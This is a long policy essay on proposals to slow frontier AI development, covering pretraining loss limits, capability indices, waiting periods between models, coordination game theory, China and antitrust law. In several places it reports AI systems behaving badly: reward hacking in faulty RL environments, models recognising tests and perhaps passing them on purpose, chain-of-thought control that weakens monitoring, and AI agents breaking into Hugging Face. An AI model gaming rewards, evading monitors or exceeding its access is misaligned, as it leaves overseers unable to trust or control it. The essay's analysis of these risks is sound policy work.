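The index also can't be measured as early as the loss, because a company has to finish training a model before testers can see what it can do. A dangerous model may therefore already exist by the time testers find that its score exceeds the limit.

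### Kaplan's three objections

In a post on 4 December replying to Pachocki, Kaplan welcomed the OpenAI figures and published Anthropic's own, going back to Claude 1. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but gave three reasons against basing a limit on it. 机器之心 reproduces most of his evidence.

His first objection is that the loss does not reflect what a model learns in RL. The table compares the losses in Kaplan's post with two versions of the index, Anthropic's and Epoch's. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

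| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), known as 3.6 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

Epoch's figures differ from Anthropic's by up to about two points here, but they confirm the pattern. The three Sonnets have almost the same loss, yet the last scores more than ten points above the first. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is worse for Pachocki's proposal because the order is reversed. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was about ten points more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to RL.

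Mowshowitz notes that in OpenAI's data, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153. A limit based on loss alone would have registered almost none of this progress.

This is a good argument against using loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. It may also be less relevant to 2026 than to earlier years, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Even so, METR found that the index had not accelerated nearly as much as the loss, so a given fall in loss does not reliably produce the same gain in ability.

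Kaplan's second objection is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. A company could make its loss look worse by changing how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) at the end of training, or by training the model on an objective other than predicting the next token. The finished model could be just as good after RL. Customers never see the loss, so making it worse would do the company almost no harm. A company that wanted to lower its index score, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. This difference is smaller for a model that stays inside the company, because no customer would notice a deliberately poor test result.

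#### Would a limit on loss make training more dangerous?

The third objection is the most serious because it implies that the limit could do harm. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into RL on smaller and cheaper base models. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns rewards. If an environment gives rewards incorrectly, a model can learn to earn them dishonestly, and more intense training makes this worse. Kaplan linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

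Kaplan also compared four models that had gone through later training together. In an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. He thinks they generalise better from alignment training.

He called this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2, which had the best score, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A model that behaved well because it knew about the test would also score well.

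Evidence from OpenAI suggests that stronger pretraining has its own danger, because as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepted this finding and added that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its chain of thought on request better than earlier models. But he argued that the models used as monitors would improve too, and on balance he judged it riskier to limit pretraining and leave RL unrestricted. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a limit on one stage of training should come with some limit on the other.

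Kaplan also warned that companies would use the time during a pretraining limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang, which a company could apply quickly once the limit ended or a rival could steal. They would restrict research on better pretraining methods as well. The same problem affects Anthropic's own six-week pretraining delay.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that it would gain time even if progress later caught up, and that companies could add limits on other stages once they had a first standard. But they think existing base models may already be good enough for RL alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a perplexity limit would not slow development for long.

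#### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and also tracking an index of what finished models can do, the results of tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research while people remain involved. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models, and companies would wait before using a new model for capabilities research.

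Tracking several quantities at least answers a complaint Mowshowitz had made a few days earlier, that Anthropic preferred tests of ability but had not named a concrete metric. It would also catch models like o3 that improve through RL. But it doesn't limit development until companies agree what to do when the measurements conflict. A company under commercial pressure would have an obvious reason to rely on whichever figure allowed it to continue.

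Kaplan's figures also show why the measurements must cover internal models. In August, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. In November, it had another unreleased model with a loss of 0.225 and an index score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A limit that applied only at release would not have covered either unreleased model.

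### The share of research that AI does

If the main worry is recursive self-improvement, a more direct approach is to measure how much of the development work AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three metrics: how much AI research AI leads, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents' actions on the company's systems, and how the company divides its compute among uses. On the first metric, the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development.

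The three metrics are more useful together. A rising AI share is less worrying if people can still understand and interrupt what the agents do. The compute figures would show whether a company that promised to slow down had moved resources away from capabilities research. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing, and plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such metrics.

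The first metric depends heavily on its definition. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, but writing code is different from leading a project. A company could keep its reported share low by having an employee formally approve each experiment that an AI system had chosen, designed and run. Counting lines of code, on the other hand, can make AI's contribution look too large. Anthropic acknowledges that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thought was somewhat too high.

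A limit could instead apply to the speed of research, but separating AI's contribution from other causes is difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

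Tadepalli disputes that share. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a reason to buy more compute for experiments. Once he accounts for the extra compute, AI's own contribution falls below half. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Specialists with unusual access disagree this much about one company, so the measure is better suited to warning than to setting a precise legal limit.

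### A wait between models

A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14-day trial or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, limits how soon an AI model can help improve its successor. A company can use records of when training ended, and of who then used the model and for what, to prove that it complied, without anyone having to agree on how intelligent the model is.

Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 60 days and the wait adds to that time. That interval is close to Anthropic's recent pace, since its chart includes unreleased models from August, September and November. Without a wait, the company would produce about 6.1 generations a year. A 14-day wait would lengthen the interval to 74 days and reduce the number to 4.9, a cut of 19 per cent. A 75-day wait, in the middle of Amodei's range, would lengthen it to 135 days and reduce the number to 2.7, a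 cut of 56 per cent.

The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, losing only the extra help from the new one. If the new model speeds up research by 20 per cent over the old one, a 14-day wait would lengthen a 60-day generation by only about two days. A 75-day wait would lengthen it by twelve, because researchers using the old model would finish the next generation in 72 days, before the wait ended. The company would probably have spent some of the wait testing the new model anyway. It could also save up ideas for a larger improvement in the next generation, so progress would not fall in proportion to the number of generations.

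The wait would matter more if AI did most of the research and each generation depended heavily on the one before. If a company could then produce a generation every 20 days, a 75-day wait would reduce the number from about 18 a year to fewer than four. Amodei wants to prevent such rapid development, which is why a rule that places little burden on companies now might still be valuable later.

Companies could weaken the rule in several ways. They could use the new model to generate training data for an older one and then use the older one, or describe useful capabilities research as safety research, which Anthropic's trial exempts. They could also improve their models in small steps and argue that no single step was large enough to trigger Amodei's legal wait, which would apply only to a "significantly more capable" model. Regulators would have to decide how large a step counts and whether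 to measure it from the last model or from the last one that triggered a wait. To do so, they would again need something like a loss or an index.

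## Would slowing down make AI safer?

Suppose every developer slowed down together, so that nobody lost ground to a careless rival. Would anyone be safer? The case for a slowdown rests on four claims:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than the methods for keeping models safe.
2. This gap is dangerous.
3. Safety researchers could narrow it if they had more time.
4. Companies would use the extra time for safety, not to prepare the next jump in ability.

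### Are capabilities outrunning safety methods?

On 20 November 2026, METR released new evidence on AI capabilities in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

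The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

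AI could widen the gap between capabilities and safety because it is already very good at research that has a score to improve, as much capabilities research does. In a test described in Anthropic's June essay on recursive self-improvement, Claude sped up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Safety research, such as designing a good evaluation, often has no such score. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, safety falls behind even in a company that divides its staff evenly between them.

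But AI can also help with safety research if the results can be scored. Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

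METR's figures are more reliable for the trend than for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon reported as a working week might therefore be anywhere from about two days to more than two weeks.

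Equal multiples in time horizon do not always mean equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise Anthropic cited, from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, was within this easy range. The next rise, to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, was entirely above it.

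The recent acceleration in AI capabilities may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR separately estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

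All of this measures only capabilities. Nobody has a comparable measure for safety methods, so the claim that safety methods are falling behind rests on particular cases, such as OpenAI's difficulty monitoring Astra and isolating its research systems. These cases make the claim plausible but do not show how fast the gap is growing.

### What would researchers do with the time?

Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying alignment on them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models cheat, deceive and break into systems, so researchers can provoke these failures, look for the causes and test remedies.

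But the same objection may apply to today's models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, researchers can learn only part of what they need from current models. Amodei's reasoning also implies that time becomes more valuable as models approach the dangerous level, which favours a slowdown that grows stricter rather than one that is strictest at the start.

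Extra time can be useful even without progress in alignment research. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the world's most important software. Anthropic reports that the difficulty in cyber defence has now moved from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough. With each month before attackers have a comparable model, people can repair more of these flaws.

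Amodei's estimate that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on companies using that time to advance alignment. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years to make the risk very small. They doubt that the field is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Both views can be true, since cutting a risk from 20 per cent to 10 would greatly reduce it but still leave it very large. But in November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and on this he and Lifland's group disagree. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that claim more than he argues for it. Nobody has aligned a superintelligent system, so neither estimate can be based on a past case.

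The time that the proposed measures would gain is easier to estimate. Lifland modelled a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement in a company's models from January 2027. In his model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if companies kept it up throughout. The model is very uncertain, but the legal wait that Amodei proposes seems to gain only a small part of the year or two he hopes for. Larsen and Dean think their proposed cap on research computing power would gain roughly a year, which is much closer to that goal.

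A speed limit does not require companies to use the extra time for safety work. Anthropic's transfer of more than a hundred employees to safety work suggests that it would, but other companies might use the time to prepare their next models. Amodei's rule that models may not pass certain levels without better safeguards gives companies a stronger incentive to work on safety, because they must do so to resume progress. The rule's weakness is that someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and prefers caps on research computing power.

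### Would progress only build up and arrive later?

A slowdown could make AI less safe if chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime. Suppose governments halt large training runs for a year, during which the supply of chips triples and training methods become three times as efficient. When the halt ends, a developer can train a model with nine times the effective computing power of the last one. Without the halt, the developer would probably have reached that level through several models, each of which researchers could have tested. The halt would delay a dangerous model but also leave less warning before it arrived.

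This objection is much stronger against a stop followed by an unrestricted restart than against pacing, under which developers would still produce the intermediate models. Governments could also limit the size of each step after a halt, or restrict what accumulates during it. Scher and colleagues would restrict both training and research into better algorithms, and would monitor chips. Some ideas may not accumulate at all, because much progress in algorithms may depend on methods that emerge only at larger scales of training, which nobody could discover during a halt (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

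Stored chips are a more serious concern. Anthropic expects that once AI systems build their own successors, the pace will depend on the available computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. A large stock of chips would then make the acceleration sharper. Davidson asks whether AI could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks the recent doubling in speed shows that a shortage of computing power doesn't prevent all such gains, but a shortage could still slow research later. If it does, slowing chip production is an important part of any slowdown. Otherwise, existing chips may be enough for runaway progress, and limits on how companies use AI in research matter more.

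A related objection is that limiting one kind of training shifts effort to another, as Kaplan argued about pretraining. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay implies that continuing research cancels out more than 90 per cent of the delay. This is a good reason to limit research broadly, but broad limits are also more likely to restrict safety research. Anthropic's 14-day trial avoids this problem by letting safety teams use the new model immediately.

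### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, faster progress would save people who would die during a slowdown.

Suppose that AI could eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the present total, and that a slowdown delays this by one year. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The slowdown is therefore worthwhile if it reduces that chance by more than about 0.4 points. This rough estimate counts only people alive now, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction.

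A year's delay would probably do less medical harm than this. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, so faster AI progress would not eliminate the whole wait for new treatments. People could also keep using existing models, which Anthropic expects to bring major changes even if capabilities stopped growing today. But if the slowdown only leads to a sudden jump in capabilities later, it may not reduce the risk at all, and then it would not justify even a small medical harm.

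An early slowdown could also reduce support for a later one. If companies slow down in 2027 and nothing terrible happens, voters and investors may decide that the sacrifice was pointless and refuse a longer slowdown when models are more dangerous. This worry is most serious for people who think the last months before models reach the dangerous level are the most valuable.

There are two good reasons not to wait for those months. Lifland sees Anthropic's 14-day trial partly as practice, and companies that have worked under a short wait will be better at managing a long one. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer countries delay an agreement, the more likely chips are to spread and AI is to start speeding up its own development, which could make monitoring impossible. A modest rule that an agency can tighten seems the best compromise, because it is a light burden at first and sets up the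 systems needed for stricter limits.

### Are the risks overstated?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. An extrapolation from the capabilities index implies that, on 1 September, the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

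This is strong evidence against using benchmark trends to predict when AI will replace researchers, but weaker evidence about how fast AI research is moving, because a tool can speed up a researcher's work even if it can't reliably complete long tasks. Naam considers the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies, and criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data.

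Low reliability is also less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker may need only one success, while an employee wants a tool that works nearly every time. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is more than 99 per cent. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents.

If the sceptics are right about capabilities, a fixed wait would delay AI development for little benefit. A rule that takes effect only at a capability threshold would delay it much less, because no model would reach the threshold for years.

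### Pacing or a full halt?

Others think pacing is far too weak. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely. The halt could last decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The limit is a hundredth of the level at which California's law applies, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

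Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can directly give a model a particular goal or reliably explain its choices. Companies have not even solved easier problems, such as stopping jailbreaks and preventing models from cheating to earn rewards. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, and nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters. The researchers admit that a halt would give up benefits, create some risk of authoritarian control, end America's lead and impose costs on industry, but they think racing towards superintelligence is worse.

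Whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on its length. On the same rough assumptions as before, a 20-year halt would lead to 600 million deaths, while removing a 10 per cent chance of extinction would save 800 million lives on average. The halt would have to remove at least three-quarters of that risk to be worthwhile, unless one also counts future generations. Two years of pacing would be far better if it could reduce the risk nearly as much. If it would achieve little, as Scher and colleagues believe, the smaller loss of life is a poor argument for it.

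Amodei accepts a halt in principle, as a last resort, but denies that one is needed now. He and Scher's group disagree mainly about whether researchers can learn enough from each generation of models to make the next one safe. If they can, a long halt would deprive them of the models they need to study. This is a particular problem for Scher's group because it expects the worst problems to appear only in more advanced systems, so researchers would have to solve them during the halt without having observed them. The group would reply that first observing them in a system nobody can control would be worse.

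Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but after seeing the 14-day wait he thought 85 was closer. He wants the car to stop. Slowing down is enough only if the driver can see further than the car's stopping distance. For AI, this depends on tests that reveal a dangerous model early enough. Tests did reveal the failings of GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, so they can give some warning. But its predecessor often seemed to notice when it was in a simulation, and nobody knows whether such tests would expose a more capable model that was trying to pass them.

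## Can companies slow down alone or by agreement?

A company may believe that everyone would be safer at a slower pace and still keep racing, because it cannot make its rivals slow down too. In a simple game theory model of this situation, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

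| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is A's best choice either way, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI laboratories in the summer of 2026.

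A promise to slow down changes nothing unless breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose outsiders always detect a company that races while its rival keeps the promise, and the penalty is 2. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from keeping the promise, so neither company has a reason to cheat. But mutual racing is still stable, since a company that slows while its rival races gets 0 instead of 2. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p to A, while racing is worth 2 whatever B does. Slowing is therefore better for A only if p is above two-thirds. Detection also has to be fairly reliable. If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, the average penalty falls to 1, and cheating is worth 3, the same as keeping the promise.

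The table leaves out several things that matter for AI. There are more than two companies, and each additional one makes it less likely that all will comply. If each of five rivals is 90 per cent likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 59 per cent. But real companies choose repeatedly and can respond to a breach by racing again, which deters cheating even without an outside penalty, unless the cheat gains a lead that nobody can recover from. Companies can also slow down only a little, and one that is well ahead risks less by doing so.

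The table also shows only what the companies gain, not how everyone else is affected. Two companies that want to keep their prices high face the same payoffs, but the public is better off if both "race" by cutting prices. This is why a court can see an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe as a cartel.

### Slowing down alone

Much depends on whether slowing alone is as bad as the 0 in the table. Anthropic has argued that it is. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's view in June that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it thought was missing. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The company gives a similar reason for building frontier models at all, which Lawfare quotes it as calling "a calculated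 bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier. Anthropic used the same argument in February when it withdrew its promise to pause.

A company that pauses alone might achieve little, or it might do harm, but only if the company that takes the lead is less careful. The next company in line is not necessarily the least careful one. In November 2026 Anthropic's closest competitor was OpenAI, which had paused training twice since July and cancelled the release of a model. One could still think OpenAI less careful than Anthropic, since its agents broke into Hugging Face. Felstead points out that every laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and each will then conclude that it should keep going. A company's belief that it is more careful than its competitors is therefore weak evidence that it is.

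The effect of slowing down alone also depends on which danger the company is trying to reduce. Withholding a model does little against misuse if a rival sells a similar one, but some dangers come from a company's own systems. If OpenAI stopped training its agents, it could make another break-in by them less likely, whatever Anthropic or Google did.

#### How much slack a leader has

A leading company can slow down for a while without falling behind its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the AI race, which suggests that it has some room to slow down. But its lead seems small. On 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on its capabilities index, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous best. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, five points is a lead of about four months. Six days later, Epoch AI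 reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

The same episode suggests that a short pause need not be ruinous. OpenAI paused for four weeks and cancelled a release, but it caught up with Anthropic, the leader, less than a month after it restarted training. It might have overtaken Anthropic without the pause, and it said that pausing had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Still, this outcome was far better than the 0 in the table. A six-month pause would be much riskier, because a rival could gain more ground in that time than the lead any American company has recently held.

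#### Whether rivals follow

A company that acts alone may also change what its rivals do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Anthropic says its 2023 policy had this effect, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built classifiers like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Promises to use embedded evaluators spread faster. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026, and four days later ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman had called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

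These examples are all measures that rivals can copy fairly easily, since a framework or an office for evaluators doesn't stop a company from releasing its next model on time. Companies have a worse record on restraint that would delay their models. Felstead notes that no laboratory paused in response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, because none could be confident that the others would follow. The letter was a request from outsiders, so it doesn't show how rivals would respond to a leader that had already stopped. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is a better test, but it is only days old.

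A company acting alone can therefore improve its security and monitoring, give outsiders access, and delay a model by some weeks without giving up much. Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a long pause. As a middle course, a leader could announce how long it will pause and say that it will extend the pause only if rivals pause too. This gives rivals a reason to join and limits what the leader loses if they don't.

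### China and the size of the lead

An agreement among all the American companies would still leave out China. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down unilaterally would cede the frontier to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap. People with this worry see the two players in the table as countries, so they would consider even a fully coordinated American slowdown unilateral.

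Estimates of the American lead vary. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Amodei estimates that democracies rarely lead authoritarian countries by more than six to twelve months.

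All three could be right, because they measure different things. A model can do well on common benchmarks and still be further behind at a specialised skill such as hacking. Raschka's comparison also covers only publicly available models. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored about seven points higher than its best released one on the company's own index, roughly half a year's progress at the recent rate. Chinese companies may also have better unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

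If American companies slow down alone, they can delay their progress by only as much as their lead before Chinese companies catch up. Suppose the Americans are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, while Chinese companies advance at the Americans' normal speed. The Chinese companies catch up after L/(1 − s) months. With a three-month lead, this takes six months if the Americans go at half speed and fifteen months if they go at 80 per cent. In both cases, American progress is by then three months behind where it would have been. A gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period. By Raschka's estimate, American companies could delay by three months before losing the lead, whereas Amodei hopes for a year or two.

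This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a follower's speed depends partly on the leaders' speed. A developer that is behind can copy published methods and train its model on a better model's answers. It loses some of this help if the leaders slow down or keep their models private. Matching the leaders is also easier than overtaking them. Nobody knows how much the leaders' speed affects the followers'.

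#### Chip export controls

Export controls on advanced chips are one way to gain more time. If a shortage of chips held Chinese developers to 80 per cent of their normal speed, American companies could also slow to 80 per cent and keep the same lead indefinitely. This is why Amodei can argue both for pacing and for refusing to sell China advanced chips.

It is less clear how well chip restrictions work. A shortage of chips should slow both the search for better methods and the training of large models. But a company with fewer chips can still adopt methods discovered elsewhere, and Kaplan says such methods have mattered most lately. Chinese developers have come within about three months of the best public models despite years of American restrictions on the most advanced chips. The restrictions may have helped, since Chinese developers might have been level without them. But the small gap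 makes it risky to plan a long slowdown on the assumption that controls will preserve the lead.

The controls could also make an agreement easier or harder to reach. The United States might offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, or China might see them as proof that the United States wants to win the race rather than slow it.

#### Which dangers depend on China

Open-weight models limit what a slowdown by the closed laboratories can achieve, whoever leads. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, a slowdown therefore helps only until an open-weight model matches the closed models' capabilities. If open-weight models lag by three to seven months, that time is short, though defenders can use it to repair software.

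Runaway self-improvement is different because it would most likely begin at the company furthest ahead. Slowing that company would delay the danger even if the others continue, until one of them reaches the same point. The China objection is therefore weakest against Amodei's waiting period, which targets this danger, and strongest against a long halt to all frontier training.

Amodei answers the objection with a series of possible agreements with China, according to ABC News. The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and setting a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold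 War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is reasonable as long as both sides slow down, which depends on whether each can detect a breach by the other.

### Why an agreement can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements among competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, or automatically, whatever the justification. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could fall into the per se category because it is, in form, an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products.

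The court's approach could decide the case. If it considered the pause automatically illegal, the companies could not defend themselves by showing that it had made AI safer. They would have a better chance under the rule of reason, but the court might still not accept safety as a benefit. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. In passing the act, Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so companies could not argue that their industry was too dangerous for it.

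Agreements to limit output are not always automatically illegal. Felstead quotes a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits without further inquiry. The Court weighed the effects of the football limits because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, but it still struck them down. AI companies would find this exception hard to use, since none of them needs an agreement with its rivals to sell a chatbot.

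Felstead sees more promise in the argument that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from these companies, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that only a failed safety test could trigger. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, class actions and triple damages. Federal officials could not remove that risk by promising not to sue, because state attorneys general decide for themselves whether to sue.

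#### Safer and riskier forms

The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. It notifies the other companies, and they pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small, because Section 1 covers only agreements. A formal contract among the companies to pause carries the greatest risk. The scheme is easier to defend if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might find an agreement among rivals anyway.

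A similar ranking applies to other proposals:

| Form of restraint | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires all companies to slow down | Very low | The legislature has to pass it |
| Each company slows down by its own decision | Low | Rivals may not follow |
| Companies share safety standards but set their own pace | Usually moderate or low | Standards can exclude smaller rivals, and may not slow anyone |
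| Each company contracts with a common auditor who can order pauses | Moderate to high | A court may see an agreement among rivals |
| Companies agree directly on a pause or speed limit | High | A court may find it automatically illegal |

Companies can also take the same step one after another. Courts do not treat parallel conduct by itself as an agreement, so OpenAI can follow Anthropic in adopting embedded evaluators. The legal risk grows if the companies discuss their plans beforehand, or if each company's restraint would make sense only as part of a common plan.

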